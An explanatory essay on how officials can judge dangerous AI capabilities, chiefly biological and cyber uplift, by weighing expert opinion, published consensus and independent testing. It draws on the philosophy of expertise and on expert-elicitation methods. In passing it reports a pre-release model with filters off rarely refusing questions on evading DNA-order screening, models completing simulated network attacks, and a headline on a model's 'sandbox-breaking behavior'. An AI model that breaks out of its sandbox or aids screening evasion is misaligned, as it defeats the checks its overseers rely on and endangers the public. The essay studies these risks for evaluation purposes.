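# Judging dangerous AI capabilities by expert opinion, published consensus and independent testing

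## Three ways to find out whether an AI system is dangerous

Assessing dangerous AI capabilities means finding out, preferably before release, whether an AI system can cause large-scale harm or help someone cause it. The large developers focus on biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. The executives and government officials who must act on the findings are seldom virologists or security engineers, so they have to rely on people who are.

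OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 illustrates how little time there is to judge a new model. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November. A non-biologist had those three weeks to decide whether the model could help a novice make a virus. SecureBio found it highly capable on biology benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers), with no distinct step up from earlier models. These findings help, but a model can do well on benchmarks without being dangerous, and the lack of a distinct step up is reassuring only if the earlier models were safe.

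### What the question means

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do, or help a person do, that could cause large-scale harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on testing for such capabilities, lists nine, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and manipulation, and gives tens of thousands of deaths as an example of the scale of harm. It distinguishes capability from alignment, which is about whether a system tends to use its abilities harmfully. A model that obeys its user perfectly can still be dangerous if that user wants to cause harm.

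A model's skill alone does not make it dangerous, either. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The actor therefore matters as much as the model. Good advice on growing a virus may greatly help a group with a laboratory but does little for a person without one.

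Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with the other resources they have, such as the internet. The measured uplift can depend on which task is chosen. In one study that Musheno describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus that people with only the internet had. In a laboratory trial, 153 participants had to do the work rather than describe it, and AI systems from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed the whole sequence of steps.

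A capability threshold is a level of capability that a developer or government sets in advance and must act on when a model reaches it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. The comparison is with the tools available in 2021, so a model can reach the threshold without being more helpful than today's internet. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes complete beginners.

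Turning such words into numbers takes further choices. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It answered 78.3% of the questions on a biorisk knowledge test correctly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, because safety training can hide what a model knows. That score was 85.0%, so the model exceeds OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% for High only if refusals count as correct. Counting them is the cautious choice, and OpenAI kept the High classification, but an 80% score on a knowledge test is still only indirect evidence on the question about novices and viruses.

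Other companies have the same trouble. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has conceded it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower biological threshold. The paper also reports that, in tests on a simulated corporate network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a full attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk and added safeguards, as it had committed to do for models at that level. Claude Mythos Preview was the stronger model but triggered no such protocol, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

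### Where an answer can come from

A decision-maker can survey domain experts, people trained in the field where the harm would occur. These experts can judge questions that nobody could safely test, such as whether a terrorist group would overcome the practical obstacles. But their judgement cannot establish what a particular model does, especially if they have never used it.

Published consensus is broad agreement among experts in a field, stated in a report, review or survey. It shows which claims have held up under expert scrutiny. But it cannot cover a system that appeared after the text was finished, and experts have not reached a consensus on some questions.

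The remaining source is independent evaluation, in which people who do not work for the system's developer test it using methods they choose themselves. The results show what the model did on the tasks tested, but not what a determined person would achieve with it outside the test. The gap between the two is wide in biology. Anterola and colleagues find that existing tests mostly measure the informational stages of making a weapon. The later stages depend on materials and on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, and the field has no agreed way to test what an AI system contributes to those stages.

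### Why deference is unavoidable

All of these sources require the decision-maker to defer, which means believing something because an expert says so, without being able to check the reasons. The philosopher John Hardwig thought that a conscientious official who instead read up on virology and judged independently would probably end up with worse beliefs.

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a layperson, B, who has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a proposition, p. B's reasons support the claim that A has done the necessary inquiry, but they add nothing to the case for p itself. B may lack the training to repeat the inquiry, or to see why A's reasons are good ones. Hardwig concluded that B should usually defer to A anyway, because B's own judgement would rest on a cruder inquiry. B can sensibly ask another expert about A, but would then be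 relying on that expert too.

Specialists are in the same position, and this part of the argument matters most for AI. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported measurements of short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then searched some 2.5 million photographs and found 47 usable events. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. Hardwig wrote that an expert is an expert partly because he so often takes the layman's role within his own field.

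Work on AI risk also relies on what other people supply. To estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues took a baseline of about $500 billion a year from another team, which had surveyed 27 earlier estimates. For one type of attack, they copied the success probability of each phase from a study of ransomware, and they call the result a placeholder. SecureBio could test only the versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI supplied. An early version with the outer safety filters off rarely refused requests on a test about evading DNA-order screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI sent another version that refused every request. The official who reads the final report relies on SecureBio's biologists, who rely on OpenAI to have supplied the right model.

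Hardwig accepted that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. When honest experts disagree, he thought the layperson must either suspend belief or reach a belief on some "admittedly nonrational basis". Someone who must decide by a set date whether to release an AI system cannot suspend belief for long, and experts do disagree about the danger. For *Anonymous answers*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity specialists about AI. One saw no threat at all in ChatGPT, while another thought AI systems might be incredibly skilled at creating bioweapons within a year.

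### Choosing between experts

Alvin Goldman thought the layperson had more to go on than Hardwig allowed. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might have for trusting one expert over a rival:

1. The arguments the experts give. One of the 80,000 Hours interviewees argued that complex laboratory work is far too hard to learn from a language model; another, that models would soon tell malicious users what they had not known to ask.
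2. Agreement by other experts. An official can count how many biosecurity specialists take each side.
3. Appraisals by people who assess experts, including the degrees and posts that institutions confer. 80,000 Hours vouches for its interviewees as trustworthy and established in the field.
4. Interests and biases. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports, and a reader should know that before weighing its view of either company's models.
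5. Track record. If a virologist predicted the result of the 153-person trial before it ran, anybody can now mark the prediction right or wrong.

The arguments are the weakest of these for a layperson, although they count for most among specialists. Goldman explains this by distinguishing exoteric statements, which a novice can check, from esoteric ones, which belong to the field of expertise and which a novice cannot check even when they understand the words. Expert arguments consist largely of esoteric statements. Suppose one virologist says that a model's protocol leaves out a step and that a beginner would fail without it, while a colleague says the step is trivial. The official cannot tell who is right or how much the step matters to the conclusion.

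The official can watch how the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman counts that as an inconclusive sign that the first has more expertise. He is warier of quick, fluent replies, because a well-coached witness can give those without knowing more.

Counting heads has a trap of its own. Let H be the claim in dispute, and write X and Y for the events that two experts believe it. In Goldman's Bayesian treatment, the strength of their joint testimony is the ratio

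$$\frac{P(X \mid H)\; P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)\; P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

A second expert's agreement with the first adds evidence for H only if it is more likely when H is true than when H is false. For example, a first expert might believe H 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Their belief in H then doubles its odds, so an official who started at 50% should move to about 67%. If an equally good second expert agreed after working independently, the official should move to 80%. If the second expert merely follows the first, the figure stays at 67%, no matter how many other experts do the same.

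Experts on AI and biology may not form their opinions independently. One of the 80,000 Hours interviewees estimated that only a small group worldwide had spent more than a few hundred hours on the subject, and people in so small a field read and talk to each other. The interviews are also anonymous, so readers cannot look up anyone's credentials, funding or past predictions. They can judge only by the editors' recommendation and the arguments themselves.

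Goldman thought track records were perhaps the best evidence a novice can get. Some statements that only experts can assess now can be checked by anyone later. Hardly anyone can work out today whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must have some method that the rest of us lack. Goldman admitted that novices can only occasionally find these records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to him, doubts that laypeople can reliably settle which expert to believe at all. That doubt is fair, but Goldman asked only whether a novice could be justified in giving one expert somewhat more credence than another, and an official who must decide anyway can use even a small difference.

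### Slow expertise and fast systems

The eclipse is an easy case because the sun and moon will not have changed by the time anyone checks. A virologist's knowledge of how viruses grow also lasts for years, but AI systems change much faster. In the autumn of 2026, within weeks of GPT-6.2 Astra, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026) and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities. A security expert who had assessed the earlier version would have needed to assess the new one, even though their knowledge of security was still up to date.

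Opinions about AI therefore spoil quickly. 80,000 Hours published its interviews about a year after conducting them and warned that some of the experts might have changed their minds. One had said that anything a language model could tell you was already discoverable with Google. The protocol-writing study has since given a reason to doubt that, at least for non-experts working on paper. (The same expert had added that time could easily prove him or her wrong.)

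Test results also go out of date, and how fast depends on what caused them. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, read the participants' transcripts from the 153-person trial and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The trial's result might hold for some time if the only obstacle were participants' lack of tacit knowledge, but a better model can remove the obstacle of bad advice. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about the models of late 2026 than it first appears.

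A model's behavior can change from one week to the next even if its name stays the same. SecureBio now regularly reruns 542 biology prompts on models already in use. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. This concerns which prompts a model answers rather than its underlying knowledge, but users without special access can get only the answers it gives.

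Frequent model replacement weakens track records most, because they take longest to build. By the time a trial has shown who was right about one model, its developer has usually replaced it, and the official wants to know about the replacement. A good record then shows that an expert judged an earlier system well, but not whether that skill carries over to the next one.

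## Deciding which experts the question calls for

Judging whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon requires experts from several professions. Virologists know how hard the laboratory work is, and AI evaluators know what the model can do. Experimental social scientists study how people actually use a model, and security analysts study who would want to attack. Forecasters can then use the others' answers to estimate how likely the outcome is. An official who puts the whole question to only one of these experts will get guesses about the parts outside that expert's field.

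### Splitting the question

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how to divide it. Luca Righetti wrote the report for GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation. It covers a single scenario, in which one person or a group of up to five causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti estimates the harm by multiplying six quantities:

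$$\text{expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

The table gives his rating of the evidence for each one, along with the specialists best placed to judge it.

| Parameter | Meaning | Specialists | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, actors | People with a given level of education and enough money | Statisticians of education and income | High |
| L, laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Virologists, AI evaluators, experimental social scientists | Low; experts disagree |
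| O, operational success | Share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory | Security and law-enforcement specialists | Medium |
| R, radicalisation | Share who would try in a given year | Terrorism researchers, intelligence analysts | Low; experts disagree |
| E, escalation | Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Virologists, epidemiologists | Low |
| D, damage | Deaths if it does | Epidemiologists | High, from natural pandemics |

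Testing a model provides only some of the information needed to estimate its risk. Righetti imagines a trial in which an AI system raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points, and supposes that it also helps people write workable attack plans. His estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% range: 0.15% to 13%). An evaluator could measure the ten-point increase. Reaching the 1.0% figure also requires estimates of how many graduates there are, how many of them would want to carry out an attack and how often a released virus would spread, and an evaluator has no special knowledge of any of these.

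Virologists seem the right experts to ask whether someone could reproduce a virus in the laboratory, but they disagree. Some of Righetti's interviewees thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. His survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions) implied a success rate of about 11% for people with doctorates in laboratory biology. An earlier panel of 12 experts had estimated 55–75% for highly skilled people. Righetti settled on 20% for people with doctorates and 1% for science graduates.

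Part of that gap may come from how long people keep trying, which virologists are no better placed to judge than anyone else. The 11% allows for people who give up. Righetti assumes that about half of would-be attackers drop out with each doubling of the time required. He based this mainly on terrorism cases and the survey, and roughly checked it against how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. The assumption has a large effect. On the survey's figures, people willing to work for at least six months account for 85% of the successes among science graduates, so an AI system would have to speed beginners up a lot to change the total.

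An official also cannot collect six answers separately and multiply them. Several reviewers of Righetti's draft pointed out that anyone who succeeded in the laboratory would probably be unusually able or determined, and therefore better than most at the practical side too. Suppose that 1% of a group would succeed in the laboratory and 20% of the group could handle the rest, which multiplies to 0.2%. If 60% of the people who succeed in the laboratory could handle the rest, the right answer is 0.6%. A security specialist who knows that most lone attackers are incompetent might well say 20%, so the official has to ask specifically about attackers who have already made the virus.

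### Judging outside one's field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes epistemic trespassers as experts who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack that competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne counts someone as an expert only if they have enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls a question hybridized if it needs evidence or skills from more than one field, as the question of how dangerous AI is in biology clearly does.

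Experts in biology and AI can each trespass on the other's field. The interviewee who told 80,000 Hours that language models offered nothing beyond Google also made a claim about machine learning. They doubted that AI would matter as much in biology as elsewhere, reasoning that biology is messy and harder to model with machine learning than chess. Another interviewee complained that people from the technology field have long oversimplified how easy it is to misuse biology, and had heard for 20 years that some new technology would make everyone a potential bioterrorist. An AI researcher would trespass in this way by concluding that a beginner could now grow a virus because a model outscored virologists on a written test.

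Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. A virologist might say that AI research contains nothing relevant to the danger, but they would need to know a good deal about AI research to say so. They might say that virology alone settles the matter, but then it is odd that informed people still disagree. Or they might say that their scientific skills carry over. Ballantyne expects this defence to be among the most common and discusses it at the greatest length.

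Skills sometimes carry over from one field to another. In a 1941 experiment in Cincinnati, boys fired a BB gun at an underwater target, and some of them first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the depth, those boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit the target again. But the new task was very similar to the old one. Ballantyne reads the wider research as showing that transfer between different fields faces obstacles, and that people who fail at it often believe they have succeeded. Even experts whose skills transferred completely would still lack the other field's evidence. A good virologist may be able to spot a badly designed AI trial but may not know what the latest models can do.

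Ballantyne recommends that experts either learn the other field or confine their confident answers to narrower questions within their own. Splitting the question as Righetti does makes those narrower answers useful, although some of the parts, like laboratory success, still require more than one field. Ballantyne also allows experts to answer conditionally, so an official could ask a virologist how many more beginners would succeed if they had an assistant that correctly diagnosed most of their failed experiments. An AI evaluator could then say whether the model is such an assistant.

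Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that experts who trespass on another field can be justified more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they know how to defer and to whom. By deferring, they mean taking the other field's opinions and the shape of its debates very seriously. This seems right for the overlap between AI and biology, where an 80,000 Hours interviewee said that nobody was yet an established expert. If everyone kept to their own field, nobody would work on the overlap. Ballantyne objects only to confident opinions, and thinks it can be fine to investigate another field's questions. An official can therefore listen to a virologist on AI, but should ask which AI specialists the virologist has consulted and what they disagreed about.

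### Practising a field and talking to its practitioners

People who learn a second field often learn to talk about it rather than do it. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an informed conversation with the people who do. A government adviser who has spent years talking to virologists may have interactional expertise. They can tell when a claim is eccentric and which laboratory to call, but they cannot draw on their own experience to say why an experiment keeps failing or how long a beginner would take to fix it.

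Contributory expertise doesn't require a title. Collins and Evans's best-known example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England. When fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached their hills, the farmers knew things about their flocks that mattered, but the official radiation scientists gave that knowledge little weight. Similarly, a technician who trains new staff every year may be a better source on beginners in a laboratory than an eminent professor who last did an experiment in the 1990s.

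They also argue that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialism. Such scientists can be misleadingly sure of themselves. Specialists involved in a dispute keep hearing counter-arguments and so are slow to become certain, while scientists just outside the field hear a simplified account and make up their minds sooner. If a well-known biologist who works on neither viruses nor AI is more confident than the people who do, the official should probably discount that confidence.

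A review in American Scientist of Collins and Evans's later book, *Rethinking Expertise*, objected that their scheme makes sense when a problem clearly belongs to one specialty, but works less well when many specialties have competing claims to it. That is a serious limitation for AI and biology. It matters less for a question about radicalisation or laboratory technique than for the question of danger as a whole, which is another reason to split the larger question. Collins and Evans would give experts no more say than other citizens on whether a 1.0% yearly chance of an epidemic is acceptable, because that is not a technical question.

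### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Much of what experts say about AI is intuition, because so little data exists. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through practice and good feedback. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions although they had expected to disagree, since Kahneman's research showed how intuitive judgement fails and Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition works.

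Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Long-term political forecasters do not meet them, and in Philip Tetlock's long study of their forecasts, highly educated specialists were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people become confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repetitive.

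Virologists do well by this standard when they judge work in their own laboratories, where they see experiments succeed or fail and watch many students learn. They have far less experience with unsupervised beginners using an AI assistant, which is the case an official cares about. The experts who forecast the 2025 laboratory trial generally overestimated how many participants would succeed. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and think it is normal in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud.

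AI evaluators get feedback faster than other experts, since they can give a model a task and see at once whether it completes it. Someone who does this daily should develop a good feel for what a given model can do. That feel may not last, because models keep changing, and a review of professions that Kahneman and Klein cite found that expertise develops more readily when the thing being judged stays the same. Evaluators also get no feedback on whether a high score leads to harm. Experimental social scientists can measure how people use a model, so they need intuition less, but there have been too few large trials for anyone to learn to predict the results.

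There is least reason to trust the judgement of security analysts. That review found that experienced people performed poorly in some professions, including intelligence analysis, and biological attacks are so rare that analysts may never learn whether their judgements about them were right. But analysts may still have useful information that others lack. Righetti notes that national security agencies may hold private data on how many people want to cause an epidemic. An official should ask analysts for that data, or a summary of it, and give less weight to their general sense of the threat.

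Forecasters get good feedback on questions that resolve within months, such as how a trial will turn out. An event with a 0.15% chance each year happens on average about once in 670 years, so nobody can build a record of predicting it. A superforecaster's past success is evidence of careful reasoning about probabilities in general, but not of knowing how likely this event is.

### Novices or trained people

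Experts can give different answers about a model because they have different users in mind. Most uplift studies have tested novices, but critics say trained people would become dangerous first.

One reason to study novices is that they far outnumber experts. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have both a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money for the equipment, while about 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Novices also have the most to learn, so a good teacher could change their prospects more. They are easier to study too, because researchers can recruit people with almost no laboratory experience and assign them to two groups that should be much alike. Experts are harder to match, since they include both recent postdoctoral researchers and professors with 20 years in virology.

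The critics argue that trained people can use a model's new ability long before beginners can, because they know what to ask and can tell when the model is wrong. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, people with some training may have been benefiting for years. Past cases give the critics some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a biodefence researcher. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on written biological-threat tasks in 2024, access to the model raised the accuracy of doctoral-level experts by 0.88 points out of ten and that of students by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the result is only weak evidence for the critics' view.

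Righetti's central estimates suggest that both sides are partly right. The table shows the product of these estimates for his two more educated groups, excluding everything after the laboratory work. "With AI" means with a system that passes the thresholds described earlier.

| | Laboratory biology doctorates | Science and engineering graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million |
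| Could make a known virus: now / with AI | 20% / 40% | 1% / 11% |
| Would try in a given year, per million: now / with AI | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| Capable attempts per year: now / with AI | 0.009 / 0.018 | 0.006 / 0.132 |

In Righetti's estimates, the small trained group currently accounts for more of the risk than the graduates, but with AI the graduates would account for about seven times as much as the trained group. He also counts some 200 million people without such degrees, who contribute less than the graduates in both cases. The current ordering is uncertain because his range for the success rate of people with doctorates runs from 5% to 50%. The figures with AI describe an imagined system, and no trial has measured them.

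A trial on novices could miss a model's effect on experts. Using the same figures, if a model doubled the success rate of people with doctorates and did nothing for anyone else, capable attempts by the two groups together would rise from 0.015 to 0.024 a year, an increase of 60%, but the trial would find no effect. The critics are right that this is a gap, and no published laboratory trial seems to fill it. One proposal is to have each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, so that researchers can compare each expert's two results. Randomly assigning a hundred or so experts to two groups might also work.

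The word "novice" obscures some of the disagreement because it covers people with very different training. Righetti's graduates include biologists who have worked in a laboratory and civil engineers who have never entered one, and OpenAI's definition of a novice also requires some relevant technical background. Many of the people the critics worry about, who have some training and a few specific gaps, could be classed as novices or not. When an expert says that novices gain nothing from a model, an official should therefore ask what those novices had studied and whether a biology graduate would also gain nothing.

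If the question is about trained users, the official can also simply ask them. A virologist who has worked with the model for a month can say which problems in their own research it solved. They may misjudge how much time it saved them, so a timed comparison would be better, but they know the work they are describing. They would not have that knowledge if the official asked them about beginners.

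## Surveying experts and combining their answers

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts and combining them into an answer that officials can use. The organisers recruit a panel, word the questions and have each expert answer privately. The experts then see or discuss each other's answers and can revise their own, and the organisers combine the final answers. The organisers' choices can affect the result as much as the experts' knowledge does.

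The best-known way to survey experts and combine their answers is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. Experts fill in a questionnaire, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and fill it in again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or senior colleague to sway the others. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a later variant in which experts also answer privately twice, but discuss their first answers as a group in between.

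*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA to estimate how much AI systems help people carry out cyberattacks.

| | Delphi study | IDEA risk modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much harm will each of 24 risks cause by 2030? | How likely is each step of one type of attack, given an AI system of a stated ability? |
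| Panel | AI-risk experts, 34 to 163 for each risk | One group who know both AI and cybersecurity |
| Between answers | Charts and anonymous comments | Group discussion, with superforecasters questioning the reasoning |
| Combination | Mean of the answers | Equal-weight mixture of the experts' ranges |
| Effort | Three online surveys in three months | Up to a month of part-time work for one risk model |

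The Delphi study can help a government decide which risks to look at first. An official deciding about one model needs a level of detail closer to the IDEA project's, which will be hard to get in three weeks.

### Recruiting the panel

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people found through conferences, publications and recommendations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The views of the other 80% are unknown. More panellists joined through a public sign-up form and professional networks, and the response rate for that group can't be calculated. Panellists needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. The organisers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than their colleagues.

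The figure of 272 also overstates how many people contributed to each result. Panellists rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and 84 of them claimed expertise in cyberattacks and weapons, a category that covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The entry criteria did not require training in any of those fields, and the published breakdown of the panel covers regions and employers but not scientific disciplines. The result therefore shows what people who work on AI risk think, and an official would need to survey virologists separately to learn their views.

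Some panellists also drop out before the end. In this study, 214 people (79%) finished all three rounds, which is good for a long survey. It would still be worth checking whether the 58 who left held different views at the start, since people in a minority may tire of defending their position.

Murray and colleagues had few suitable experts to choose from, because their questions required people who understood both AI and cyberattacks. They expect to find even fewer for biology, which has less in common with AI. Elicitation is too expensive for many projects, so researchers often supply the numbers themselves. Anterola and colleagues did this for their cyber thresholds in July 2026, and wrote that a mature version would replace their figures with IDEA estimates and other evidence.

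Organisers who pick a panel by hand can largely determine its answer in advance, so an official should ask who was invited and on what criteria.

### Wording the question

All the experts must understand a question in the same way, and ideally someone could later check the answer. "Could this model help terrorists?" meets neither condition. A better question would be, "Out of 100 biology graduates who each have a working laboratory and this model, how many would make influenza virus within six months?"

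Saeri and colleagues asked panellists to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, which let them express uncertainty instead of choosing a single level. On average, the panellists gave cyberattacks and weapons a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody adds safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

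A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion are very different events. Cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year by the estimate Anterola and colleagues used, so AI would need to add only 4% a year to cause another $100 billion of losses in five years. One panellist might have been thinking of cybercrime and another of a pandemic. The 21% includes both, and an official responsible for biosecurity cannot separate them.

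Pilot tests catch some problems of this kind. Six experts tried the survey while thinking aloud and said the original financial threshold for a catastrophe, $10 billion, was too low. The organisers raised it to $100 billion but left the level below unchanged, so a $50 billion loss no longer fitted any level. Other problems came up only during the study. In the comments on AI systems that work better for some groups than for others, one panellist asked whether to count all the harm (total risk) or only the harm that would not have happened without AI (uplift). Panellists who interpret this differently are answering different questions.

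The panel also rated each risk on the assumption that governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures against it. Their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from cyberattacks and weapons then fell to 12%. The organisers kept the description of the measures short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. That worry was reasonable, but panellists may have imagined quite different policies, so an official cannot use the result to decide which measures to take.

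Murray and colleagues worded their questions much more precisely. They might name a coding task and ask how likely a cybercrime group would be to develop a particular type of malware if it had full access to an AI system and that task was the hardest the system could solve. "Could solve" means succeeding more than nine times out of ten, on that task and on easier ones. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve relating test results to probabilities. When a new model appears, an official can run the test and read the probability off the curve without consulting the experts again.

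This partly solves the problem of expert opinions going out of date, but it relies on the benchmark. A real model may solve a hard task but fail an easier one, which the curve does not allow for. The experts also have to guess everything else a system could do from the hardest task it can solve.

Small changes in wording can have very large effects on experts' answers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the AI Impacts project, the median date for human-level AI moved by 69 years when the question referred to occupations instead of tasks. The forecasts are now out of date, but the gap is still a useful warning. Some people would say that automating every occupation is harder than doing every task, but few would have expected such a large difference.

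The format of the answer matters most for rare events. In another survey from 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as being struck by lightning. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an AI-free bioterrorist epidemic, 0.15%, is small enough for the format to be a concern. An official who asks about such a risk should try both formats and put little trust in either answer if the two are far apart.

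### A panel that predicted its own vote

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One 2025 question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

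Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that predicting what share of a panel will choose a scenario is different from estimating the scenario's probability. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 70% or 90% rather than 55%. Similarly, two experts who expect 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario would both answer 30%, even if one is sure of that figure and the other is barely confident in it.

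The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out how far apart the numbers could be. To adapt the example slightly, suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is

$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 0.36$$

This expert should answer 36%, although they think the chance of rapid progress is 23%. That answer is best because the institute scores answers by their squared error, which rewards predicting the average. If it used the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share that the expert expects in the more likely case.

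Few respondents probably did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what respondents were supposed to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. The 23% is therefore probably a mix of predicted votes and ordinary probabilities, in unknown proportions.

The institute asked for predictions of a vote because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. A vote has a definite result, so the organisers can score the predictions. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that it is useful to know what a stubborn person expects their peers to say, because that separates the person's own view from the panel's. titotal replied that one question cannot do this. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or that the panellists will vote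 at random.

titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a second question about the panel's vote, which the institute could score. This seems clearly better, since it adds little work and the direct question is the one most readers care about.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but nobody can find out what each respondent meant. The institute also pointed out that its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that an error in one of 18 questions did not invalidate the rest. The error has no bearing on how accurate the panel's other forecasts are.

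Bouchard originally complained about the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one included household robots that can unload a dishwasher, so respondents who expected less progress had no lower option, which Bouchard thought might push their answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The organisers could test for this effect by randomly splitting the panel in half and giving each half a different version of the question.

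### Answering, discussing and answering again

Experts should answer privately before they hear from each other. If they talk first, the organisers cannot tell whether two people agree because each reached the same answer independently or because one persuaded the other.

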